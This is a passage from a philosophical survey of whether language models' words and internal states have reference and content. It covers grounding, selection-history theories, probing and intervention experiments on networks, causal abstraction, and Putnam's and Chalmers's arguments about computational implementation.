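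The aardvark case also shows less than Kripke concluded. It shows that deciding to use a name for something new breaks the chain, but the chain could still continue by default when nobody does this. A model trained to continue text as its writers would have done hasn't adopted "Napoleon" for anything new. But a default rule may cover too much. A parrot that picks up "Napoleon" hasn't started a new use either, and few people would say it refers to Napoleon.

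However, whether the parrot refers to someone is a different question from whether the word it utters is someone's name. If a recorded message announces that Peano's lecture is off, its word "Peano" refers to Peano, although the answering machine intends nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen address only the question about words. One could consistently hold that a model's word "Peano" refers to Peano and that the model itself never refers to anyone. Jessica Pepp also defends reference without intentions. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, credits her with the view that something other than intentions gives a model's words reference.

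Hattiangadi and Schoubye's second premise allows for intentions that aren't conscious plans. Sita has an implicit intention if her concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat". They give several reasons to think that nothing in a model plays this role. Before a model processes text, a program splits it into *tokens* (frequent sequences of characters, not necessarily words) and gives each a number. "Bat" gets the same number, and so the same vector (a list of numbers), whether the sentence is about caves or cricket. The same kind of network can also be trained on protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in its vectors marks them as standing for language. Finally, training rewards only correct predictions of tokens, so they say that if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next token.

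The point about "bat" is true only of the network's first step. The network then changes each word's vector according to the words around it, so "play" in "the children play" ends up with a different vector from "play" in "theatrical play" (Schüle 2024, *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*). When a model answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, the state that leads to "bat" is therefore likely to differ from the one that would lead to it in a cricket report. If that state represents bats, it is very close to what Hattiangadi and Schoubye say disambiguates Sita's word. They would deny that it represents bats, because we could interpret any set of vectors in endless ways. But the same is true of patterns of firing neurons, so their argument depends on what gives an internal state its content.

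Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever proposed in 2021 that a system's word can refer to whatever was the dominant source of the information it received with that word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one vector for "Muhammad". If the dominant source for that vector was a famous boxer, the model would refer to the boxer even when telling some other Muhammad his credit score. Here too, a model that uses context could avoid the problem, and Rhee notes that models do distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. But Rhee thinks a causal chain back to the right city doesn't explain how a model selects that city in a given conversation. An account of reference in language models needs to describe their internal organisation as well as the history of their words.

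### Photocopies and new sentences

A photocopy of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* means what Carson's text means, though the photocopier has no intentions. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether a model's output could have derived meaning in a similar way, and test the idea on much simpler programs. One program chooses each word by matching the previous 999 words against its source texts. With that much context, it copies passages, and the copies keep their meaning. Another program draws single words at random, in proportion to how often they occur. Each word comes from a source text, but nobody put the words together to say anything, so the sequence doesn't inherit the connections between words that a meaningful sentence has.

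Language models fall between these programs. A model can write a sentence that nobody has written before, so there is no original for it to preserve. But the word order isn't random, because it depends on how people arranged words when they wanted to say something. Lederman and Mahowald propose that a model's outputs are meaningful because they are causally sensitive to whether its training text was *intelligible*, that is, whether someone could understand it by the conventions of the language.

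Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply with a thought experiment. Suppose a community wrote the same strings as English speakers but meant very different things by them. A model trained on that community's text would have the same internal numbers and outputs as one trained on English speakers' text. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models are sensitive only to the statistical patterns that accompany intelligibility. The thought experiment does seem to show that a model doesn't respond to meaning as such, but it doesn't rule out derived meaning. A photocopier would also make identical marks from either community's books, and each copy would still mean what its original meant. The thought experiment is more of a problem for the claim about sensitivity, which Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how new sentences are meaningful. The case that single names have borrowed reference seems stronger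 than the case that whole sentences have borrowed meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold that readers give a model's text *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly will read "bat" in the answer as the animal, because only that reading is relevant and likely to be true. This explains how people can learn from text that means nothing. But it explains equally well how they would find the intended meaning if there were one, so the usefulness of models isn't evidence either way about whether their text has meaning.

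### The vector grounding problem

In 1990 Stevan Harnad asked how anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more symbols, never to the things the symbols are about. He called this the *symbol grounding problem*. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem with vectors in place of symbols, and call it the *vector grounding problem*. Their question covers the model's internal states as well as the words it produces.

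Researchers use "grounding" for at least five different connections, which Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish as follows.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris", or a map of Paris, and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A concept and sensory or motor representations in the same system | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of a kick |
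| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's interpretation and another's | Two people checking that they mean the same dog |
| Epistemic | A word and a store of facts | A diagnosis program and its database of medical rules |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds of grounding connect representations with more representations. For relational grounding, this is close to Newman's objection that indefinitely many networks of words could be coherent, and that something beyond the network has to pick out the one that fits our world. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

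Coelho Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to test whether sensorimotor grounding would help, as many people expect. Millions of people receive an implant at birth that records everything they sense and every movement they make. A network then trains on the recordings by predicting the next few seconds. It would connect words with sights, sounds and movements as thoroughly as possible, but like a language model, it would only process data that other beings had produced by interacting with the world. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, which would probably make the network more capable, but Coelho Mollo and Millière see this as a difference of degree.

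Their own solution has two conditions, which Coelho Mollo and Millière, in a 2026 post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, restate. An internal state is about something if

1. it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long and indirect causal chain, and
2. evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system to persist or reproduce.

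The first condition is easier for a language model to meet. *Understanding AI* (2024) describes models as having indirect causal contact with the world through the language of people who have direct contact. Human beings rely on similar chains for quarks and ancient cities, although, as Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge, not for everything. "Information" has to mean something weaker here than it did for Dretske, who required certainty, because people write many false things. Text about Peano makes some facts about him more probable but doesn't guarantee them.

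Even if a model meets both conditions, Coelho Mollo and Millière don't conclude that it understands anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks why successful reference would still matter. One answer is that it makes it possible for the model itself to be wrong. A model whose state is about Peano misrepresents him when it gives a wrong answer about him, whereas the same answer from a model whose states are about nothing is false only as its readers interpret it.

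### Which training could supply the history

Two stages of a language model's training are the main candidates for its selection history. In *pre-training*, a training algorithm adjusts the network to predict a very large body of text. In *fine-tuning*, further training makes certain kinds of answer more likely, often using human ratings.

Pre-training keeps whatever improves prediction. A state that tracks facts about Peano will often improve prediction, because people often write true things about him. But if most texts credited Peano with Gödel's theorem, a state that led the model to credit Gödel would make its predictions worse. Pre-training rewards agreement with the text, whether or not the text is true, so the states seem to acquire the function of tracking what people write. This fits well with Quentin Ruyant's conclusion in a 2026 paper, as Reynolds reports it, that models represent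 a class of appropriate linguistic production rather than the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that pre-training could still be enough in some formal domains. Which moves are legal in a board game depends on the position, so a network trained to predict legal moves will do better if it has a state that tracks the board. The suggestion is plausible because a complete record of the moves played determines the position exactly. Most text doesn't determine the facts about its subject in this way, since a well-written article about Peano can still be wrong.

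In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Fintan Mallory assumes that trained networks can represent their training data, or more general features of it, and asks which parts of a network do so. The answer affects what a selection history can explain. The vector a model first assigns to "Peano" is the same in every sentence, so its function could at most concern what all uses of the word have in common. A vector the network has adjusted to its context could have a more specific function.

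Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument relies on fine-tuning. If developers train a model to answer accurately, its success depends on how the world is. This training preserves the states that help the model give true answers because of the information those states carry, as the second condition requires.

Schüle objects that this kind of tuning controls the output without significantly altering the internal representations, and that earlier models had similar semantic abilities without it. The objection doesn't refute the argument, because selection can give a trait its function by preserving it as well as by changing it. But preservation gives a state its function only if the state survives because it helps. If fine-tuning is so light that the state would have survived even if it had led to false answers, its function still comes from pre-training.

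Another difficulty is that raters can reward only what seems true to them. If they all believe that Peano proved the incompleteness theorem, they will reward the model for saying so, and training will keep the states that track their opinions. Dretske's jay raises the same problem, because its brain state indicated both the butterfly's toxicity and its pattern. We could reply that raters approve of answers in order to get true ones, as the jay avoids the pattern in order to avoid poison. But then the raters' intentions would settle what the model's states mean, as Fodor said a teacher's intentions settle what the pupil has learned. This wouldn't make the account circular, because the raters' thoughts have content independently of the model. The model's states would, however, have a meaning somewhere between original and derived, since their content would no longer need an interpreter but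 would have come from people's purposes. Training that checks answers against something other than opinion, such as whether a program runs, would avoid this difficulty for the subjects it covers.

A state with a suitable history might still not match any human concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could lead models to track features of the world that people have no words for, even though people wrote the text.

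### Getting round the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that a model's internal states may track things in the world, but deny that this gives the model any grounding of its own. On their view, a model detects patterns in how people describe Paris rather than patterns in Paris itself. Human writers have already connected words with things by perceiving, acting and answering to one another for what they say. A model uses the results, so it avoids the grounding problem without solving it.

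They set this out formally. Let h be the situation of a person with a question. P_human(h) is the set of propositions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources in that situation, and P_AI(h) is the set that a person would read off the model's answer. The answer is sound if

- P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

and it contains a *hallucination* if it includes any proposition outside P_human(h). On this definition, a hallucination can be true. If a company's customer-service assistant answers a programming question correctly, it still goes beyond the material it was meant to rely on. In their diagram of the process, an arrow for experience connects people with the world, but the model has no such arrow, and it is the human reader who turns its output into propositions.

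The definition is useful for sorting errors, but it doesn't support the conclusion about grounding. The diagram leaves it to the reader to assign meaning to the output, an assumption that Mandelkern and Linzen dispute. The stronger argument is that any link a model has with Paris depends on links that other people made. But so does a historian's link with an ancient city, and Floridi and colleagues count reading reliable historical documents as a way for a person to be connected with a place. The historian has also perceived other things, while a text-only model has perceived nothing. Whether every thinker must have some direct connections is a reasonable question, but it concerns the whole system and doesn't show that a particular borrowed name fails to refer.

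### Correcting a fresh error

Suppose a bridge in Paris closes the day after a model's training ends. The model may still have states about the bridge, but the closure can't affect them, because they depend on what the bridge was like when people wrote about it.

Reynolds doesn't dispute that language models refer, but he argues that explaining how they refer doesn't establish which new mistakes they can detect and repair. In his example, the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead" might come from a calibrated instrument with logs and later checks, or from a model that produces it because such numbers are common in laboratory reports. The sentence has the same content in both cases, but only the instrument's result depends on the sample, and only in that case could someone trace and correct an error.

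A text-only model can inherit the effects of past corrections, since people fixed many mistakes before it trained on their writing. Reynolds calls this *derivative* answerability, and contrasts it with *live* answerability, which needs a current route from the facts to the output. For *corrective control*, the system must also be able to recognise, using a sufficiently independent check, that its answer conflicts with the evidence, and improve the answer as a result. A model that writes a program, runs it, reads the error message and fixes the code can do this for some errors.

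Different additions should therefore help with different tasks. Reynolds predicts that looking up documents will help most when a model lacks access to records, and that images will help with some perceptual tasks before they help with calibrated measurement. He also expects training on people's preferences to improve conversation before it improves accuracy. He offers these predictions as tests of his account, not as results.

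Floridi and colleagues think cameras and robot bodies don't help give a language model's words content, because a vision system only relates words to pixels and a robot only processes sensor data, without the kind of experience people have. That standard seems too strict for reference, since a human brain also works from signals sent by the eyes. If experience is what matters, the objection is no longer about a missing causal link.

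Coelho Mollo and Millière think that cameras and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A model that receives images might represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot doesn't change what the model's states have been selected to do. They see more promise in recent systems trained on images, language and movement together, such as Google's Gemini Robotics. Some of these systems' internal states survive training because they help the robot act successfully, so success doesn't depend only on what people think of its answers.

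Tool use also makes it less clear which part of the system has the content. Suppose a system looks up the current temperature in Paris and reports that it is 9°C. Its word "Paris" may refer to the city because people have written about Paris for centuries, while the number depends on a thermometer there now. If the thermometer gives a false reading, the report will be wrong about Paris, though nothing in the language model has changed.

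## What experiments on language models' internal states show about representation

Researchers can record every number in a language model while it runs and can overwrite any of them, which nobody can do with a brain. They can therefore test part of what theories of content say about such models. Coelho Mollo and Millière, for example, hold that a state represents a thing only if it carries information about that thing and training kept the state because it carries that information. Experiments so far have mostly tested whether a state carries the information and whether the network uses it.

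### Reading a state and changing it

At each layer, a network's activity is a vector h, which is a list of numbers. A *probe* is a small separate program that researchers train to predict some fact from h. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, w·h + b, while a non-linear probe can combine them in more complicated ways. If the probe does well on inputs it wasn't trained on, the activity varies with the fact.

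A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe extracts. Similarly, you can tell how hard a laptop's processor is working from the warmth of its case, even though the processor doesn't use the case's temperature in its computations.

An *intervention* changes h while the network is running. If a state represents some fact, giving it the value it would have if the fact were different should change the output to match. Researchers often take the new value from another input. Suppose we think a network that adds two-digit numbers has a state for whether to carry a one. The state should indicate a carry for 27 + 64 and no carry for 18 + 11. If we copy the state from the second sum into the first, the network should answer 81 instead of 91.

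A probe measures how a model's internal state depends on the input, and an intervention measures how the output depends on that state. Neither usually involves changing the things the text describes. When a probe distinguishes Paris from Rome, for example, the researchers have changed a word in the input, not the cities themselves. To find out whether the state would have been different if Paris had been somewhere else, we would have to work out what people would then have written and what state training on that text would have produced.

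*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three criteria for a state to represent something in a given task. The state must carry information about that thing, the system must use the information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. Probes can test whether the state carries the information and interventions can test whether the system uses it, but misrepresentation is harder to test.

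### A board inside a network

Othello is a two-player game played on an eight-by-eight board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which are then turned over, so a disc can change colour many times after it is placed.

Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on lists of moves from the game Othello to predict legal next moves. It received no picture of the board and no statement of the rules. A non-linear probe could still recover the board position from the network's activity with high accuracy. When the researchers edited that activity to represent a different position, they could in some situations control which moves the network predicted.

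Linear probes did badly in this study. Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. The network represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" relative to the player about to move, rather than as black, white or empty. The same pattern therefore means black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for "black" fails because it uses the same weights on every turn, while a non-linear probe can take account of whose turn it is. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to detect "mine" and "yours" instead, the probes worked, and simple vector arithmetic was enough to change the network's predictions.

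The original probe therefore failed because of the categories the researchers chose, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information is missing. A probe can also succeed without a deep network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe for the board works even on a network with a single layer.

It is less clear what the network's states are about. Much of this work used games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random, with no physical board or discs. On a causal theory, the best candidate for what the states represent is the position as that program tracked it. Someone who thinks content comes from structure could say that the states represent positions in Othello, just as Cummins's adding machine represents numbers that have never caused anything.

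### Places and capitals

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2 models, which are trained on ordinary text, the names of places, people and works. From the models' internal activity, linear probes could estimate the latitude and longitude of a place or the date of an event, even for names the probes hadn't been trained on. The probes can't have memorised the answers for those names, so they must be picking up a general pattern. But the result mainly concerns what the activity contains, and leaves open how much the models rely on this information when they answer a question.

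Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported interventions on a much more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". They found activity inside the model that seemed to represent Texas, although the question doesn't mention Texas. When they replaced it with activity that seemed to represent California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model uses an intermediate step. It is less clear how typical the case is, because their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

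Knowing what a state does can also help to predict behaviour in new cases. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Jing Huang and others on tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers, where the price might be in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Finding the states that matter on familiar versions of a task helped to predict when a model would get unfamiliar versions right, in some cases where other methods failed.

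Rhee takes findings like these as indirect evidence that language models have a form of reference derived from human language, but not as evidence that they refer as people do. This reading seems fair. An intervention that changes the model's answer from "Austin" to "Sacramento" shows that a state plays the role in the model's answers that a thought of Texas would play. On Block's theory, this is most of what narrow content requires. On a historical theory, the state's content also depends on why the state is there.

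### Good routes from a bad map

Some tests suggest that a network can predict well without representing its subject coherently. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York. The networks almost always produced legal turns, and a probe could usually recover the current intersection.

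The researchers then tested whether the networks behaved as if they had a map. A network with a map should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination. If the routes end at different places, it should allow some continuation after one but not the other. The networks often failed these tests. The researchers also reconstructed the map that best fitted the routes, and it contained streets that don't and couldn't exist. The failures mattered in practice. When closing 1% of the streets forced one network to find detours, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

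So a probe can succeed even when the states it reads don't fit together as a map should. For someone like Shea, who bases content on relations between states that the system exploits, this is a more serious problem than a few wrong answers. But not every network has this problem. In the same study, a network trained on random Othello games, which cover far more of the possible positions, did well on the tests, while one trained on championship games did not.

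In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then trained it further, on a small amount of data, to predict the forces on the planets. The force laws that best fit its predictions were not Newton's, and they differed between samples of solar systems.

Newton's law generated the positions in the simulation, and the network predicted them well, but this gave it little help with the law itself. Predictive success is therefore not enough to show that a network represents the law behind its data. One can object that the test measures what a network learns easily from a few examples, and that the information about forces might be present in a form that further training failed to use. The networks were also small and built for the experiment, so the results are weak evidence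 about what the largest models now represent.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

A more general objection concerns the intervention method, which researchers often use to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, with states that stand for the algorithm's variables. The usual framework, *causal abstraction*, requires corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm to have corresponding effects.

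To compare the algorithm with the network, we need an *alignment*, which assigns each variable in the algorithm a set of the network's numbers and a rule for translating their values (*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, 2023). We already know how to translate the inputs and outputs because people decided how to use the network. For instance, an input of 1 might stand for "true", and an output above 0 might count as "true". We need experiments only to align the variables in between.

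Trained networks rarely store a variable in its own neuron, so researchers first apply an *alignment map*, φ, to each layer. This reversible function turns the layer's activity, h, into an equally long list of new numbers, φ(h). The researchers assign one or more of these numbers to each variable in the algorithm. To intervene on a variable, they replace its numbers with those from another input, apply φ in reverse, and run the rest of the network. If the network's output always agrees with the algorithm's, the network matches the algorithm.

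Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any reversible function, almost any network matches almost any algorithm for the task it performs. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can;
- different inputs produce different activity at every layer;
- at every layer, some activity would lead to each possible output;
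- the network is large enough to have a separate place for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with some room left over;
- the network gives the right answers when nobody interferes.

Their proof builds φ one layer at a time. Leaving aside some details, it goes as follows.

1. Take every pattern of activity that can arise at the layer without intervening there. Give each one a new list of numbers, chosen so that no two patterns have the same number in any position. There are enough real numbers to do this, because the patterns can be listed and the real numbers can't.
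2. Each number now identifies the whole pattern it came from, and so the input. From any one of them, we could work out the value of any variable in the algorithm.
3. Now intervene by replacing one number in the list for a *base* input with the corresponding number for a different *source* input. No ordinary pattern has the resulting mixed list, so we are still free to choose what φ in reverse does with it.
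4. The mixed list identifies both inputs, so it determines what the algorithm would output after this intervention. Choose some unused pattern of activity that makes the rest of the network give that output, and have φ in reverse send the mixed list there. There are infinitely many such patterns, so each mixed list can have its own.

The addition example shows that two different algorithms can both match a network perfectly, even if it uses neither. The first algorithm adds the columns and carries a one when needed. The second finds the difference between the numbers and adds twice the smaller one, so 27 + 64 becomes 37 + 54 = 91. Suppose we take 18 + 11 as the source. It has no carry, so copying that over should change the first algorithm's answer to 81. Its difference is 7, so copying that over should change the second algorithm's answer to 7 + 54 = 61. For the first algorithm, we choose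 a φ that sends the mixed list to activity that produces "81". For the second, we choose a φ that sends its mixed list to activity that produces "61".

The map already performs the algorithm's computation. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as similar to Putnam's argument that a rock carries out computations, but stronger, because in the theorem the match also holds under interventions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tried to learn such maps, since a proof that they exist doesn't mean that anyone could find one. They used language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models had to complete passages such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order in which the names appeared.

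Using a powerful non-linear map, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained models with random parameters. They also matched it to fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which couldn't do the task. These results go further than the theorem, which assumes a network that gives right answers. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps of training, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly from the beginning.

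The maps failed to produce a match when the names in the test were all different from those in the training data. In another experiment, none of the maps could match a small network to an algorithm that copied its first input, even though the theorem suggests that a suitable map exists.

### Which maps to allow

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. One argument for it is that the next part of a network can easily use information in a linear form. In the experiment with the names, linear maps matched the largest model well only after it had learned the task, which is what we want from a test of whether the model uses the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this result suggestive but say it doesn't let them formally justify preferring linear maps.

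Some networks don't store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, studied by Róbert Csordás and others, that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored each symbol as the direction of a vector and its position in the sequence as the vector's size. A rule that allowed only linear maps would miss this encoding. Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stored one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, though they cite evidence of features that need more than one dimension.

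It would also allow some false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in the usual way, but has one added neuron that registers whether the subject is a man or a woman. The neuron's output connects to nothing, so the model behaves exactly as before. Yet a linear map can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is singular or plural.

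Let g be the extra neuron's value, say −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Let n be the activity that controls the verb, where negative values produce "is" and positive values produce "are". Both subjects are singular, so n = −1 for both. Now describe the activity with two new numbers:

- u = (g + n)/√2
- w = (g − n)/√2

This just rotates the axes by 45°. For "the man", u = −4/√2 and w = −2/√2. For "the woman", u = 2/√2. If we copy u from "the woman" to "the man" and leave w unchanged, then n = (u − w)/√2 = 2, and the verb becomes plural. The intervention has used a difference in gender to change the activity that controls the verb, although nothing in the model connects the two.

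Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a combination a *parasite feature*. They found one for this made-up rule in a real model, Pythia-1B, and another in Llama 3.1 8B, which answers over 99% of two-digit additions correctly. Other researchers, using maps that only rotate the axes, had failed to find a state for carrying a one. A slightly more flexible linear map seemed to reveal such a state, because changing it raised or lowered answers by ten, as the algorithm predicts.

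But when the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. Removing two random dimensions left accuracy at about 99.1%. So the state could control the answer, but the model added almost as well without it. The researchers acknowledge that networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence against the apparent carrying state but not proof.

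They also suggest a geometric check. In both suspicious cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the direction that changed the output, whereas for ordinary subject-verb agreement the two could be lined up. The check requires a plausible genuine case for comparison, and although a right angle is a warning sign, it doesn't by itself make a match false.

Geiger and colleagues propose a different kind of restriction. They accept that a network implements an algorithm under any map at all, because the map gives us control over the network, but they deny that every such match explains anything. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, so the map has to follow the way the network works and learns. By this standard, the failure on new names is a reason to reject the matches with untrained models. The standard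 is sensible, but how much a match must generalise depends on what we want to explain.

Even a genuine match between a network and an algorithm may not show which part of the network has the content. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not show where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables. To know that, we need the alignment, which maps each variable to a part of the network.

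### Bright greenhouses and warm ones

Suppose a network classifies two facial expressions as the same or different, and is right except about one particular pair of different expressions. We could say that an internal state misrepresents that pair as the same. But we could also describe an algorithm whose variable means "the same, or that particular pair". That algorithm would match the network perfectly, and the state would not be in error. This is Fodor's disjunction problem again. Geiger and colleagues suggest preferring the simpler algorithm, or asking whether the larger system treats the answer as a mistake and tends to correct it. Both suggestions rely on something besides how well the algorithm matches the network's states.

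The tests also rely on assumptions about what the inputs stand for. If we know that an input stands for a smiling face, an intervention can help show that a later state stands for "same expression", but it can't show why the input stands for a face.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe two communities that write the same strings but mean different things by them. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on a model trained on either community's text. On a historical theory, the two models' states may still be about different things, but if content depends only on internal structure, they have the same content. Tests confined to the networks therefore couldn't settle whether the states differ in content.

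In a different experiment, the theories would give conflicting accounts of a single network. Researchers would train the network to classify greenhouses as warm or not warm using only a light sensor, and check its answers against a thermometer. In training, bright greenhouses would always be warm. The network might develop a state that is high in bright greenhouses and causes it to answer "warm". A probe would recover warmth and brightness from this state equally well, and raising the state would produce the answer "warm". If researchers then tested the network on a cold, sunny day, the state would be high and the network would wrongly answer "warm".

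On Fodor's theory, the state means something like "bright", because brightness causes the state and warmth goes with it only for that reason. The state is therefore correct, and the mistake occurs in the step from the state to the answer. Neander would probably agree, because the mechanism that produces the state responds to light. On Millikan's theory, the state means "warm", because warmth had to be present for the network's answers to succeed in training, so the state itself is false.

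These predictions differ about what counts as an error, but not about any number in the network. If we want to predict the network's answers on other sunny winter days, "bright" is the more useful description, which favours it by Geiger and colleagues' standard. Millikan could reply that a theory of content should explain what the state is for, and that what switches it on is a separate question.

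## When a physical process counts as a computation

A flexible enough alignment map will match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical system, including a rock, carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. If that is true, and carrying out the right computation is enough to have a mind, then rocks have minds. Putnam concluded that a theory of mind can't be based on computation.

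### A rock that counts

Putnam's argument works against the simple mapping account of implementation. *Computation in Context* (2024) defines this account by a mapping f from physical states to computational states. If the system is in state p₁, and the computation's rule takes f(p₁) to m₂, the system must go into a state p₂ that f maps to m₂. The account is attractive because it uses only the familiar notion of a structure-preserving map and works for many kinds of computation.

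Suppose a rock lies in the sun while the hot-room machine takes its five readings. The rock's exact physical state never repeats. Putnam's reason was that every ordinary object receives gravitational and electromagnetic signals from natural clocks. Call the rock's states during the five readings r₁ to r₅, and label them as follows:

- "r₁ or r₄" is state 1
- "r₂ or r₅" is state 2
- r₃ is state 0

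The rock has now gone through states 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, just as the machine did. Whenever it was in state 1, it went to state 2, and it went from 2 to 0 and from 0 to 1. Putnam's example was a system that alternates between two states, A and B, for seven minutes, but the method works for a sequence of any length.

John Searle made a similar but less detailed argument in 1990. He said that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar. He took this to show that physics alone doesn't determine what a thing computes, and that an observer has to assign the computation.

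One could object that "r₁ or r₄" isn't a real state, just as the list of pairs in Newman's objection isn't a real relation. Chalmers doesn't rely on this objection because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that could support it, and he thinks whether something has a mind should be an objective matter. He also rejects the complaint that Putnam's states change over time, because "r₁ or r₄" refers to the same physical conditions whenever they occur. Putnam uses the clock only to specify those conditions.

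### States and inputs that did not occur

Chalmers's own objection is that Putnam matched the computation only to the states the rock actually went through. A system implements a computation only if being in a given state would lead it to the right next state, however it had reached the first one. The rock fails this test in two ways.

The transitions the rock did make were not reliable. It went from r₁ to r₂ under particular conditions of sun and wind, and a passing cloud might have sent it into a different state. Putnam argued that the first state determined the second, but his argument also took as given the outside influences on the rock during the second interval. Chalmers objects that if we are allowed to specify what happens to the rock in the next minute, it is no surprise that we can work out its next state.

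Another problem is that Monday's run used only three of the six clauses in the counting machine's rule, and nothing in the rock corresponds to the other three. If the room had been hot at the third reading, the machine would have stayed at 2, but the rock would still have gone into r₃. Searle's wall has the same problem, because a word processor would have done something different if someone had pressed a different key, and nothing in the wall corresponds to that.

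This is why philosophers added counterfactual correctness to the theory of implementation. Putnam had anticipated a different objection about counterfactuals, and replied that counterfactuals rely on a vague notion of similarity between possible worlds. Chalmers answers that his requirement doesn't rely on similarity, because state 1 must lead to state 2 in all or nearly all situations, however different they are from the actual one, as we expect of a law of nature.

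### A clock, a dial and a strip of paper

Chalmers then shows that a very simple system can meet this requirement if the computation has no inputs. The system needs a *clock*, which steps through a sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a *dial*, which stays in whatever position it is set to. Marks on a rock could serve as a dial.

Consider a program with four states and no inputs. State 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, and 2 back to 0. State 3 also leads to 0. A run that starts in state 1 never visits state 3. We can match the program to a clock and a dial with two positions.

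| | Tick 1 | Tick 2 | Tick 3 | Tick 4 | Tick 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Dial at B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The dial stays at A, but if it had been at B at the first tick, the system would have been in state 3 and gone into state 0, as the program requires. Every transition is reliable, including the one that never occurs. The same method works for any program with finitely many states and no inputs, as long as the clock never runs out.

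A state playback is a clock in this sense, because its position in the recording advances whatever else happens. With a selector that chooses between recordings, it implements every program of this simple kind.

Chalmers concludes that programs whose states never branch are too simple to describe a mind. A wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person does over a lifetime, but the person would have acted differently if circumstances had been different.

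With inputs, the states can branch. From state 2, the counting machine goes to 0 or stays at 2 depending on the reading, whereas a clock ignores the reading. But Chalmers points out that a system that records its inputs can still meet the conditions too easily. Suppose a device has an alarm that sounds at the right times, and beside it a printer adds each reading to a strip of paper. We can label the strips:

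- a blank strip, or one that ends in "cold", is state 0
- a strip that ends in exactly one "hot" is state 1
- a strip that ends in two or more "hot"s is state 2

Whatever is on the strip, the next reading produces a strip with the right label. All six clauses of the rule hold, even for readings that don't occur. But we, not the printer, do the counting when we assign the labels.

In Chalmers's example, one machine outputs zero whatever its input. Another carries out a long calculation to find out whether its input is a prime number, then outputs zero either way. If the first machine is given a dial and a record of its inputs, it implements the second. With automata of this kind, a system that behaves correctly needs little else to implement the right internal computation. Putnam had argued that functionalism would collapse into the view that having a mind is just a matter of behaviour. Chalmers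 grants that this nearly follows if a mind is an automaton of this kind, because any two people who behaved alike would then be mentally alike, provided each carried a dial and a video camera to record their inputs.

### Computations with separate parts

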